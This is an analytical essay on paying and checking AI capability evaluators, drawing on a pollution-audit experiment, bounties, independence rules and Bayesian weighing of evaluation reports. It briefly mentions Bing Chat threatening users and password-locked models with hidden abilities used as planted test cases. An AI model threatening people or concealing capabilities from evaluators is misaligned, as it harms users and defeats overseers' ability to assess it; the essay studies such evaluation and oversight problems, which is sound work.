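Under a scheme dating from 1996, each highly polluting plant hired and paid an auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in its smoke and waste water, and report to the regulator. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Even so, some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. An honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees, but the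 average price of an audit was about 24,000, and auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200.

The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. About half kept the old arrangement. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit.
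3. Engineering colleges back-checked a random fifth of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

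Auditors under the old arrangement usually reported that a plant was just inside the legal limit, which attracts less attention than a spotless result. They reported only 7% of airborne particle readings as over the limit, compared with 59% in the back-checks.

| | Old arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
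| Particle readings just inside the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just inside the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported more violations at plants under the new arrangement. So the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms.

Average pollution at the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in waste water and at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator reserved closure and electricity cutoffs mainly for extreme violations. The size of the fall is less certain than the change in reporting, because a few control plants with very high readings account for part of it. Capping those readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within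 the limit hardly changed.

The researchers tested the four changes together, so the results don't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution at plants under the new arrangement jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but every auditor in that group became eligible for it at the same time. Higher pay alone probably did little, because Duflo and colleagues estimate that honest work cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than a sham audit, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. They argue that the changes depended on one another. With back-checks but no random assignment, for example, an auditor would still want a reputation for leniency to win the next client.

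Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists thinks companies and governments should pool money to pay AI evaluators, an idea that Anthropic has also endorsed, according to Jefferson Public Radio. She fears a repeat of the bond-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop for the rating they wanted. Her fear is reasonable. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake. But a pool only settles who pays, so a developer that still picks its evaluator can pick a lenient one.

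*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report to one of the experiment's funders, gives preliminary results from a parallel trial in Gujarat that raised government inspections from two to four a year. Inspectors cited more plants for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers explain that an inspection was still several steps away from any penalty.

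### What carries over to AI models

A pollution reading has a true value that another person can measure. If the auditor writes 140 and the engineering college measures 400 ten days later, one of them is probably wrong, and the regulator has a good idea which. A back-check of a capability test is conclusive only when the second team finds an ability that the first team missed. Even then, the first team may have done nothing wrong, because the second may be unusually skilled. If the second team also finds nothing, the model may lack the ability, or both teams may have missed it.

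AI models are easier to check than factories in one respect. A plant's emissions change from day to day, so a dishonest auditor can blame a discrepancy on the weather or the boiler. But an AI developer can keep an exact copy of the model that the evaluator tested, so a second team can test the same model months later. An agency can also use the evaluator's logs to check how many runs the evaluator made and how much computing it used, but not whether its ideas for tests were good.

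The bigger obstacle is that an AI evaluator might finish only three large evaluations in a year, and back-checking one would reveal little about the other two. Each Gujarat auditor took many readings, so the researchers could back-check a fifth of them, get a fair estimate of the auditor's accuracy, and use that score to set pay for all of the auditor's work. Random assignment is also less valuable when only two or three organisations can do the job, since a developer can be friendly with all of them.

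Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative from the economist Rahman, in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. They didn't need this in Gujarat, where back-checks served the same purpose. Rahman's method suits AI rather well, since the password-locked models that Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built could serve as the secret change.

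### What careful work is worth to an evaluator

Some simple algebra shows how strong an evaluator's incentives would have to be. Suppose careless work costs nothing extra and never finds anything, and write:

- *c* for the extra cost of careful work
- *p* for the chance that the model has the dangerous capability
- *s* for the chance that careful work finds it, if it is there
- *R* for the reward for a confirmed finding
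- *V* for the value of the future business that a harsh report would lose
- *q* for the chance that a back-check exposes a capability the evaluator failed to report
- *P* for the penalty when that happens

A careless evaluator saves *c* but expects to lose *p·q·P* in penalties. A careful one spends *c*. With probability *p·s* it finds the capability, collects *R* and loses *V*, and with probability *p·(1 − s)* it misses the capability anyway and risks the same penalty. Subtracting one result from the other, careful work pays when:

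*p·s·(R − V + q·P) > c*

Once an evaluator has found something, it has already spent the money on searching, so only the consequences of reporting matter. It gains from reporting when *R + q·P > V*, where *R* is the reward for a finding, *q* is the chance that a check reveals a buried one, *P* is the penalty for burying it, and *V* is the value of the future business that reporting would lose. If there is no reward and nobody checks, any loss of future business is a reason to keep quiet. An evaluator whom the developer hires and may hire again is in this position, apart from its conscience and its reputation with other people. If the agency appoints the evaluator, *V* is lower and the evaluator loses less by reporting, but it still has no added reason to work harder if the fee is flat and no one checks.

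The difficulty comes from *p*, the chance that a model has the capability. Suppose careful work costs an extra $200,000, one model in ten has the capability, and careful work finds it half the time. Then *p·s* is 0.05, and the terms in brackets must exceed $4 million. If the agency back-checks one report in five, and a back-check exposes a missed capability half the time, *q* is 0.1. Even if the evaluator had no business at stake, the penalty would have to exceed $40 million, which would bankrupt most evaluators.

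In Gujarat, more than 40% of the back-check readings in the control group were over the limit, so an auditor who invented a clean result was quite likely to be wrong. The difference between the best and worst pay was only 17,500 rupees per audit, or about $350. An agency looking for a rare capability can't expect such small sums to deter auditors from inventing results.

| Arrangement | What makes careful work pay in this example | Main weakness |
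|---|---|---|
| Flat fee, no checks | Nothing | The evaluator keeps $200,000 by doing little |
| Flat fee with back-checks | A penalty above $40 million | The penalty also hits careful evaluators who miss something |
| Flat fee, with abilities planted in half the models and every report on those checked | A penalty above $800,000 | Planted abilities may be easier to find than real ones, or easy to recognise as plants |
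| Bounty for a demonstrated capability | A bounty above $4 million | False positives, and no income between findings |
| Two rival teams, with a penalty for missing what the other finds | A penalty above $8 million, if the other team is careful | If both teams are lazy, neither exposes the other |

A large penalty for missing a capability also falls on evaluators who did careful work. In the example, careful work misses the capability half the time, so a careful evaluator facing a $40 million penalty would expect to lose $200,000 on each evaluation. The evaluator would either charge the agency that much more or stop doing the work. It seems better to punish neglect, which an agency can look for in the logs, and to use missed capabilities mainly to decide whom to hire again.

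### Bounties and rival teams

A bounty rewards an evaluator for showing that a model can do something dangerous. The agency pays the $4 million bounty in the table in only one evaluation out of twenty, so the average cost is $200,000 per evaluation, roughly what the careful work costs. A small nonprofit can't rely on rare large sums to pay its staff, so most evaluators would also need a basic fee.

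Bounties also direct effort towards models that already look dangerous. An evaluator who thinks a model has a 1% chance of having the capability would need a $40 million bounty to justify the same work. If the developer has wrongly described the model as a minor update, bounty hunters probably won't test it.

The other problem is that an evaluator can now profit from a false positive. Evaluators can produce impressive results from a weak model by running it hundreds of times and reporting the lucky run, by putting hints in the instructions, or by choosing a target with poor defences. If a false claim passes the agency's check with probability *f*, and a rejected claim costs the evaluator a penalty *Q*, then inventing one pays whenever:

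*f·R > (1 − f)·Q*

With a $4 million bounty and a check that accepts 5% of false claims, *Q* would have to exceed about $210,000. An agency can reduce *f* by defining the capability in writing beforehand and paying only when another team repeats the result on tasks the claimant has never seen. Both precautions take time, during which the model may be on sale or its release on hold, so a false claim can cost the developer a great deal even if the agency eventually rejects it.

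Rival teams do much of this checking as they work, because each has a reason to look for what the other might find and to point out flaws in the other's demonstration. But if the only incentive is a penalty for careless work, two outcomes are stable. Either both teams are careful because each would expose the other's carelessness, or both are idle because neither would. Two firms that compete repeatedly and want the developer's goodwill might both become idle without discussing it.

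A bounty helps here because a team that works while its rival is idle collects all of it. But the bounty has to be larger than it would be for one team. If the teams split the money when both succeed, careful work in the example pays only when the bounty is above about $5.3 million. The most promising arrangement may be for the agency to choose two teams, pay them a basic fee, and offer a bounty for whatever either can demonstrate, with a third party to confirm it. This is expensive, so an agency would probably use it only for models near an important threshold.

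### Promised checks and expert judgement

Back-checks raise the question of who should decide which reports to check. *Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026) uses a mathematical model of financial auditing to compare two answers. In one system, experienced peers form a private view of whether a clean report is wrong, then decide how hard to check it. In the other, inspectors have no such insight but commit to a level of checking before the auditor starts work. The first system roughly corresponds to American accountants' old system of peer review, and the second to the public inspections that replaced it for listed companies after 2002.

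Commitment has an advantage that is easy to overlook. Once a clean report arrives, it is probably right, so a reviewer who decides at that point will see little reason to spend money on checking it. Auditors can predict this and take less care. An inspector who has already promised to check removes the temptation. Under the promised checks, with the symbols used earlier, the auditor's effort comes to:

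*effort = p·q·P / k*

where *k* measures how quickly the cost of effort rises. Again the incentive weakens as the thing to be found gets rarer.

Gao and colleagues find that expert judgement is better only if the experts' private information is good enough, and that promised checks become relatively more attractive when checking is expensive. Checking a capability test is expensive, since a second team has to repeat weeks of work. But an experienced tester who reads a report can often recognise a poor harness or a small budget, and this kind of private information makes expert judgement valuable. An agency could use both systems, choosing some reports for back-checks at random and letting experts choose the others. The model treats the two systems separately for clarity and leaves out favours between reviewers. Those favours could be a serious problem in a field as small as AI evaluation,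 because the person whose report you criticise this year may review yours next year.

An agency also has to keep its promise visibly. In *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026), a firm doesn't know whether its inspector is capable or constrained, meaning so short of resources that it can seldom audit. Each period without an audit gives the firm more reason to think the inspector is constrained. In one of Lukyanov's examples, a capable inspector trying its hardest audits 70% of the time and a constrained one 10%. A firm that at first thinks the two equally likely would put the chance of a constrained inspector at 75% after one period without an audit, 90% after two and 96% after three.

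After enough silence from the inspector, the firm breaks the rules even if the inspector is trying as hard as it can. A clean audit has a different effect because it shows that the inspector can still act. The result depends on several assumptions, including that a detected violation ends the relationship. Lukyanov notes that the silence may need to be very long, and that the theorem does not show that such a long silence is likely.

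Still, the distinction between a clean audit and no audit is useful for evaluators as well as for firms. If an agency publishes only the back-checks that caught someone, every other evaluator can guess that it rarely checks, so it should also announce the ones that found nothing wrong. A little evidence for this comes from Gujarat, where back-checks of the control plants began without announcement near the end of the experiment. Audit firms that had recently had such a plant back-checked reported more accurately at the control plants. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

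Repeated reports of no dangerous capability raise similar doubts about the evaluators. Lukyanov cites earlier work in which a monitor that detects nothing comes to seem ineffective, and fraud grows. A developer that has seen an evaluator miss things may conclude that its next model will pass too.

### Independence rules

Rules about who may serve as an evaluator are mostly meant to reduce *V*, the evaluator's stake in pleasing the developer. Under Article 3 of its regulation on evaluations, the European Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI developer. It must also consider contracts between the expert and any developer over at least the 12 months before the evaluation. The expert must declare interests and remain independent throughout the appointment.

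The Commission must take a recent contract into account, but the contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. The Commission must also consider how often it has appointed the expert before. This is sensible because an evaluator who depends on an agency's fees may start to reach the conclusions the agency wants.

When the regulation was still a draft, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, called these criteria narrower and weaker than those of other European agencies. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) compared the draft criteria with the rules for experts who assess medicines and food.

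| Rules | Period before appointment | Ties that count | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI evaluations, final Article 3 | At least 12 months for contracts | Ownership, management, staff, resources, contracts | The Commission takes them into account |
| European Medicines Agency | Three years | Jobs in the industry; also consultancy and advisory roles, even unpaid | Restrictions on the expert |
| European Food Safety Authority | Five years | Jobs, investments, consultancy, research funding, patents and others | The expert must declare them, and the agency publishes the declaration |
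| Uuk's proposal, from August 2028 | 12 months for any developer; up to 36 months for the one under evaluation | As in Article 3, plus research funding, computing access and advisory roles | Exclusion for the first 12 months; before that, taken into account |

The final text addressed part of the criticism by adding the declaration of interests and a power to dismiss experts who lose their independence. But Article 3 still doesn't limit the jobs an expert may take afterwards. Uuk wanted a 12-month ban on joining a developer, or forming other ties with one, after an evaluation. The gap is odd because the same regulation has a rule on later jobs for the outside lawyers and technical experts whom a developer hires to read the Commission's file. If one of them joins that developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end, both that person and the developer must tell the Commission.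 Article 3 puts no such duty on evaluators, even those who have had access to the model's weights.

Jefferson Public Radio reports that in September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law setting standards for organisations that employ evaluators and another creating a registry of evaluators. A group of experts was due to advise in November on what counts as an adequate audit and whether the largest developers should have to accept embedded evaluators. Like the certificates that Gujarat's auditors held, standards and a registry don't by themselves change who chooses or pays the evaluator, though they do make it easier to find a competent evaluator and notice a bad one.

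More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter that month in favour of standards. They asked developers to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest, and to give several groups the same access as the developers' own safety staff. Brundage and colleagues would also require standard terms of engagement, so that a developer can't seek out a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people moving between developers and auditors.

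### The danger of an empty pool

Strict conflict-of-interest rules could leave an agency with nobody qualified to appoint. Few people have run a serious test of a frontier model, and most of them learned how at a developer or while working with one. A rule excluding everyone who had a contract with any developer in the past year would probably rule out METR, Irregular and SecureBio, all of which worked on developers' models in 2026. The agency might be left with independent evaluators who lack the skill to get the model to perform well, and their report would mislead the agency as badly as a biased one.

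Uuk accepts much of this. He proposes that, until August 2028, experts with no current ties could move straight from a developer to an evaluation. The 12-month exclusion would begin after that. This compromise seems right for people who have really left, but applying it without exception would be risky because someone who helped build a model last month might have to judge their own work. The agency would lose few experts and remove the worst conflict if it barred people from evaluating the developer they recently left.

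Ties to a competitor need separate treatment. An expert who owns shares in OpenAI, for example, gains from a harsh report on Anthropic, which biases the expert towards false positives. Because the pool of experts is so small, an agency may sometimes have to accept a former employee of a rival, but it does not have to accept current shareholders, because they can sell their shares.

Agencies can also enlarge the pool of independent evaluators. The Future of Life Institute recommends training and dedicated funding for them. A steady supply of public work would help too, because an organisation can only turn down developers' contracts if it has another way to pay its staff.

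### Free access and future jobs

An evaluator can depend on a developer without taking money from it. Researchers need models to study, and a developer can supply early access, free computing or a grant, then decline to renew them. The evaluator who told Bauer-Kahan about wanting to be let back in may have been thinking of this as much as of fees. Article 3's reference to shared "resources" might cover free computing, but Uuk is right that a list centred on contracts can miss research funding, advisory board seats and informal access arrangements.

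Disclosure shows officials an evaluator's ties to a developer but doesn't make the evaluator any less dependent. An agency can do more by supplying what the developer would otherwise provide. If the agency can order access, as the European Commission can, the evaluator doesn't need the developer's invitation for that evaluation. It may still need one for its other research, so an agency that wants independent evaluators would do well to pay for their computing between evaluations too.

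The prospect of a future job with the developer is harder to deal with. Suppose an evaluator thinks a harsh report would lower the chance of getting a job worth an extra $1 million by ten percentage points. Writing that report means an expected loss of $100,000, even though nobody has offered the evaluator anything. Banning evaluators from joining the developer for a year reduces the expected loss but doesn't eliminate it, since the developer can wait a year to hire them. The ban also makes evaluation a less attractive career, which further shrinks the pool of evaluators unless the agency pays them during that year.

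## How an agency weighs the evidence it receives

An agency must decide how far to believe its evaluators' reports, however well it selects and pays those evaluators. Suppose an evaluator reports that a new model cannot take over a hospital's network without human help. The evaluator may have missed the ability, and officials should view the model very differently if the chance of a miss is 50% rather than 5%. The agency can't get these numbers from probability theory, but it can use the theory to work out what follows from them and which ones are worth arguing about.

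### Why a success proves more than a failure

If a model breaks into a test network once, and someone has checked that it didn't cheat, this shows that it can break into that network, even if it often fails afterwards. A hundred failures prove less, because the model might have succeeded with a better harness. Barnett and Thiergart therefore treat a test result as a lower bound on a model's abilities, not an upper bound.

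A failed test can't prove that a model lacks an ability, but it is good evidence if the test would nearly always have found the ability. A quick look around a small flat is enough to rule out a piano, but not a lost earring. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can tell whether testers have got the most out of a model. For misuse by people, they accept an easier standard, which is that evaluators must be better than attackers at finding what the model can do. An agency can at least estimate whether evaluators meet that standard. An AI system acting on its own is a harder case, since it might use abilities that no human tester knew how to bring out.

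A model's success on a test is also limited evidence. Two OpenAI models compromised AISI's Zero Energy network, but Help Net Security points out that the network was small and had no cloud services or real users. An agency can be nearly certain that a model can pass the test and still be unsure whether it could compromise a real network, such as a hospital's.

### From a report to a probability

The probability that an agency gives to a capability before it reads a report is its *prior*, and the probability it should give afterwards is its *posterior*. The *likelihood ratio* connects them. It is how much more probable the report is if the capability is present than if it is absent:

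posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.30 means odds of 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43.

In this invented example, the agency's prior probability that a model has the capability is 0.30. The evaluator has a 0.6 chance of finding the capability if the model has it, and a 0.02 chance of reporting it if the model lacks it, perhaps because of a faulty test.

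Of 1,000 models like this one, about 300 would have the capability, and the evaluator would find it in 180 of them and miss it in 120. Of the 700 that lack it, the evaluator would clear 686 and wrongly report the capability in 14. The agency would therefore receive 806 clean reports, of which 120 are wrong, so a clean report lowers the probability that the model has the capability to about 0.15. It would also receive 194 positive reports, of which 180 are right, so a positive report raises that probability to about 0.93.

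A positive report has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.02 = 30, so it multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by 30. A clean report has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 / 0.98 ≈ 0.41, so it cuts those odds by a little more than half. For one clean report to bring the probability down to 0.01, the evaluator would have to find the capability about 98% of the time when it is present.

The strength of a positive report depends mostly on the evaluator's false alarm rate. If the evaluator wrongly flagged 10% of harmless models instead of 2%, the probability that a flagged model is harmful would be 0.72. An agency with a positive report should therefore check for faulty routers and cheating, as AISI did with Zero Energy, before it asks for more runs.

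### When a second evaluator agrees

Suppose a second evaluator, as good as the first, also reports finding nothing. If the two evaluators' errors are independent, the second report lowers the probability from 0.15 to about 0.07. If the second evaluator always makes the same errors as the first, its report adds no information and the probability stays at 0.15. If these two cases are equally likely, the probability is about 0.11.

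Evaluators are likely to miss the same capabilities if they use the same harness, stop at the same budget or rely on the same description of the threat. Sharing a test environment also leads them to raise the same false alarms, since two teams that use a network with the same broken router will both report a success. Before counting a second report as further evidence, an official should ask what the second team could have found that the first could not. A team that has a different harness and can train the model might tell the official far more than a third team with the usual tools.

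Agreement is worth even less if the second expert has merely reviewed the first one's conclusion. Ye (2026), in *Washed Out by the Crowd?*, a preliminary draft in economic theory, studies how to reward an analyst whose work later reviewers may revise. Ye describes review with two numbers, the chance *S* that a correct report survives it and the chance *R* that it corrects a mistaken one. From these it follows that agreement is

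S / (1 − R)

times as likely after a correct report as after a mistaken one. With *S* at 0.95 and *R* at 0.6, the ratio is about 2.4, which is useful. A reviewer who signs whatever arrives has an *S* of 1 and an *R* of 0, which gives a ratio of 1, and that signature should not change anyone's mind.

Reports that seem to disagree may concern different versions of a model. Some people thought Claude Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5, and others thought it was much better. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* traces part of the dispute to testers who had used an early checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5, while AISI had tested the stronger version from April. An agency that averaged the two results would not have had a good estimate of either version.

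Evaluators can also set different tasks for the same model, as Irregular and AISI did with GPT-6 Astra, so the agency should keep a separate probability that the model has each ability it cares about. It can't rely on difficulty labels to rank the tasks, because Irregular found that Astra solved 30% of its "Medium" hacking challenges, 39% of its "Hard" ones and none of its "Elite" ones.

### Reports that never arrive

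All of this assumes that the agency receives whatever the evaluators find. If half of all positive findings were instead replaced by clean reports, because the evaluator softened the result or the developer suppressed it, the agency would learn less from a clean report. Of the 300 models with the capability, 120 would still get clean reports because the evaluator missed it, and another 90 would get them because the positive finding was replaced. Seven of the 14 false positives would also become clean reports. The agency would then see 903 clean reports, 210 of them wrong, so a model with one clean report would still have a probability of about 0.23 of having the capability.

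A similar result can occur without anyone falsifying evidence. A developer could hire two independent evaluators and send the agency only one report, choosing a clean one if there is one. In the illustration, that would leave a probability of about 0.22.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that this kind of selection already biases what governments know about AI. Their example is Bing Chat, an assistant that Microsoft announced in February 2023 and that sometimes threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. A report would have helped other researchers, but Casper and colleagues think publishing one was not in the company's public relations interest.

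If an agency knows that an evaluation took place, it can learn a good deal from not receiving a report. Suppose suppressed findings lead to no report rather than a clean one. In the illustration, 97 of the 1,000 evaluations would then produce no report, and 90 of those 97 models would have the capability, so a missing report would be as alarming as a positive one. Real evaluations also go unreported for innocent reasons, such as a test that breaks. If that happened to one in ten evaluations, the probability that a model with a missing report has the capability would be about 0.59, still about twice the prior.

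The easiest remedy for selective reporting is probably to require evaluators to register each evaluation with the agency before it begins, listing the model version and the question to be answered, and to send their reports directly to the agency. Registration wouldn't reveal whether an evaluator had rewritten a finding, but it would let the agency notice when a developer had commissioned three reports and delivered only one.

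### What a clean report takes for granted

*Declare and Justify*, in which Barnett and Thiergart ask developers to state their assumptions, suggests a way to build up a figure like the 0.6 in the illustration. The paper lists three conditions that must hold before a failed test of an existing model can reassure anyone, and considers how well evaluators could justify each. AISI's 2026 tests provide some evidence on all three.

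| Assumption | If people misuse the model | If the AI acts on its own | What happened in AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers have considered every relevant threat | Perhaps justifiable with specialists' help; harder against states | Much harder, because an AI may notice routes that people miss | Models broke Zero Energy by routes its builders had not planted |
| A model that fails the proxy task cannot do the dangerous one | Perhaps justifiable, if testers understand the threat as well as attackers do | No clear way to justify it | Mythos Preview failed a simulated attack on industrial controls because it got stuck on the ordinary computers |
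| Testers have drawn out the model's abilities | Perhaps justifiable, if testers have access that attackers lack | No clear way to justify it | GPT-5.5 fell short on one long task under a token limit and solved it every time without the limit |

The industrial example, a range called "Cooling Tower", shows a problem with relying on proxies. The model failed the range, but AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* says this doesn't necessarily mean that the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment. A criminal who already had a way past the office computers might have got useful help from it.

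An agency can treat each assumption as a probability instead of asking whether it is true. Suppose it thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the evaluator considered the relevant threat, a 0.85 chance that the proxy would then reveal the ability, and a 0.8 chance that the evaluator drew out enough of the ability to pass. The chance of finding a capability that is present is then

0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 0.61

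The evaluator misses about four in ten of the capabilities that are present, even though each of the three figures looks respectable. For an overall detection rate of 0.9, each figure would have to be about 0.965. The agency can also use the breakdown to decide where to spend money. If the proxy has the lowest figure, another month of work on the harness won't help much.

A regulator may also want to use today's test to judge the next model. This usually means looking for "precursor" capabilities, easier skills that should appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind this method. Three extend the assumptions in the table to future threats and to precursors. The other four are that the dangerous capability requires the precursors, that the precursors appear early enough for testers to notice them, that somebody tracks everything that makes models better,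 and that the forecasts are accurate. They think tracking may be feasible if developers report honestly on their data and training methods as well as their computing. They currently see no rigorous way to justify the claims about precursors, and they say forecasters have no track record yet.

AISI's experience supports caution about forecasts. Like METR, it estimates a time horizon, but for hacking tasks and at 80% reliability. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, which would make it grow nearly threefold in a year. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which implies nearly sixfold growth in a year. Leaving out any single model moved the February estimate only between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Although the February trend fitted the models it was based on quite well, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded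 both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to halt development if a developer can't justify its assumptions. For high-risk systems, those assumptions must hold with "very high probability". They think several of them are currently impossible to justify for AI acting autonomously, so their proposal would in effect halt the most advanced work now. Whether that is wise depends on the probability at which an agency should act. But the list of assumptions is useful even to an agency that would never order a halt, because an evaluator who has to estimate the probability of each one will find it hard to report only "no dangerous capability found".

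### What three successes in ten tell an agency

AISI's most widely reported result of spring 2026 was that Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", the 32-step network attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be far from 30%, and the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%. The table gives intervals for several of AISI's results, using the exact binomial method, which assumes that the runs are independent and equally likely to succeed.

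| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, The Last Ones, 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| Later checkpoint, The Last Ones, 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| Later checkpoint, Cooling Tower, 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy, 12 of 12 | 100% | 74% to 100% |
| Any model that fails all 10 attempts | 0% | 0% to 31% |

One verified success is enough to show that the capability exists, so the width of the interval hardly matters for that question. It matters for estimating how reliable the attack is and for making comparisons. The later checkpoint had 6 successes, twice as many as the earlier one, but if the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would still appear about 37% of the time. AISI had better reasons to think the later version was stronger, including its success on Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before.

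That success doesn't prove that the April failure on Cooling Tower was a false negative, because the later checkpoint was a different model and may have had an ability that the earlier one lacked. If the earlier checkpoint had also had a 30% success rate, it would have had only about a 3% chance of failing all ten attempts. With a 10% success rate, that chance would have been 35%.

A model that succeeds in about 10% of attempts needs 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so 29 runs would cost about $4,900, although failed runs might cost more if they use up their whole budget. That is a small expense compared with the five months AISI spent building the network, and failure in all 29 runs would be much more informative than failure in only a few.

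An agency can also learn more from the same runs by looking at how many steps the model completed in each one. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. An official who saw only the number of complete attacks would not know if a model usually stopped two steps from the end.

These intervals describe what would happen if AISI ran the same model again with the same tools and budget on the same network. They don't cover the errors that worry Barnett and Thiergart. If the harness is bad, running the test ten times repeats the same error. AISI drew a suitably limited conclusion from the April test. It said that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access, but that AISI could not be sure about well-defended ones.

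### A biology trial with two answers

In a biology laboratory, the question is often how much a model helps a person, and the evidence is harder to interpret. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Participants worked alone on tasks that together modelled how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

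The researchers had said in advance that they would mainly count the people who completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.759), so a newspaper could fairly have reported that AI did not help.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. Another newspaper could have reported that AI probably raises a novice's chance of success by about 40%.

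The two results are compatible because the trial was too small to distinguish between them. Hong and colleagues planned it expecting 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant roughly 12% finishing with AI instead of 6.6%.

The agency can weigh a non-significant result in the same way as an evaluator's report. Suppose it gives a prior of 0.30 to a doubling of the odds and, for simplicity, considers no effect as the only alternative. A non-significant result has a 64% chance if the doubling is real and about a 95% chance if there is no effect, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.67 and the probability of a doubling falls only to 0.22. If the official also has the actual counts, four against five, the likelihood ratio is about 0.4, because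 the group with AI did slightly worse, and the probability falls to about 0.15. The null result therefore counts against a large effect about as much as the clean report in the illustration, but someone who reads only "not significant" will misjudge how much.

The other data point slightly the other way. Of the people with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, and the AI group got at least as far on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. These comparisons deserve less weight than the main one because, with enough measures, some are bound to favor the AI group by chance. They still deserve some weight because people who get further through a procedure may be closer to finishing it.

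The trial supports only fairly narrow conclusions. Models of mid-2025 probably did not make novices several times more successful at this work, and may well have helped a little. The trial provides much less evidence about skilled users, who can tell a bad answer from a good one. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case, and the models are now more than a year old, so even a sound result may be a poor guide to the model an official is assessing.

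### Disciplining the guesses

Several of the numbers in these calculations depend on judgment, including the prior, the false alarm rate, the overlap between two teams' errors and the share of findings that disappear. Testing models whose abilities were deliberately hidden gives a partial measure of the chance of finding a capability that is present, but officials still have to judge how well those results apply to real models.

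These opinions make a large difference. The table shows the probability left after one clean report, with the false alarm rate still at 0.02.

| Prior | Evaluator finds 30% of present capabilities | Finds 60% | Finds 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.09 |

Two reasonable officials could therefore reach estimates of 1% and 42% from the same report. Casper and colleagues quote the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call estimates of the risk from human-level AI meaningless because no past data exist to calibrate them. This objection is a good one for a single event that has never happened, but it is weaker for a question such as whether a particular model will complete a particular attack, because an agency now gets answers to such questions every few months and can check its estimates against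 them. An official who refuses to give a number still has a view of the model, and colleagues will find that view harder to criticise.

The simplest safeguard is for the agency to write down its prior, with reasons, before the report arrives. Officials who choose a prior afterwards will be tempted to pick one that leads to a comfortable conclusion. Writing it down first also stops them from counting the same evidence twice, once in the prior and again in the report. The agency might start from how similar models did on the same test, then adjust up or down for what it knows about this model's training.

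Officials should also work with ranges. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) charts its results on one hacking benchmark with 95% intervals, so that readers can see when two models are too close to rank. The agency should also put ranges on its own guesses and run the calculation at both ends. If an evaluator finds 60% of present capabilities, a clean report lowers a prior probability of 0.10 that a capability is present to 0.04, and a prior of 0.50 to 0.29. If both results lead to the same decision, nobody needs to argue about the prior; otherwise, the agency should pay for a better estimate of it.

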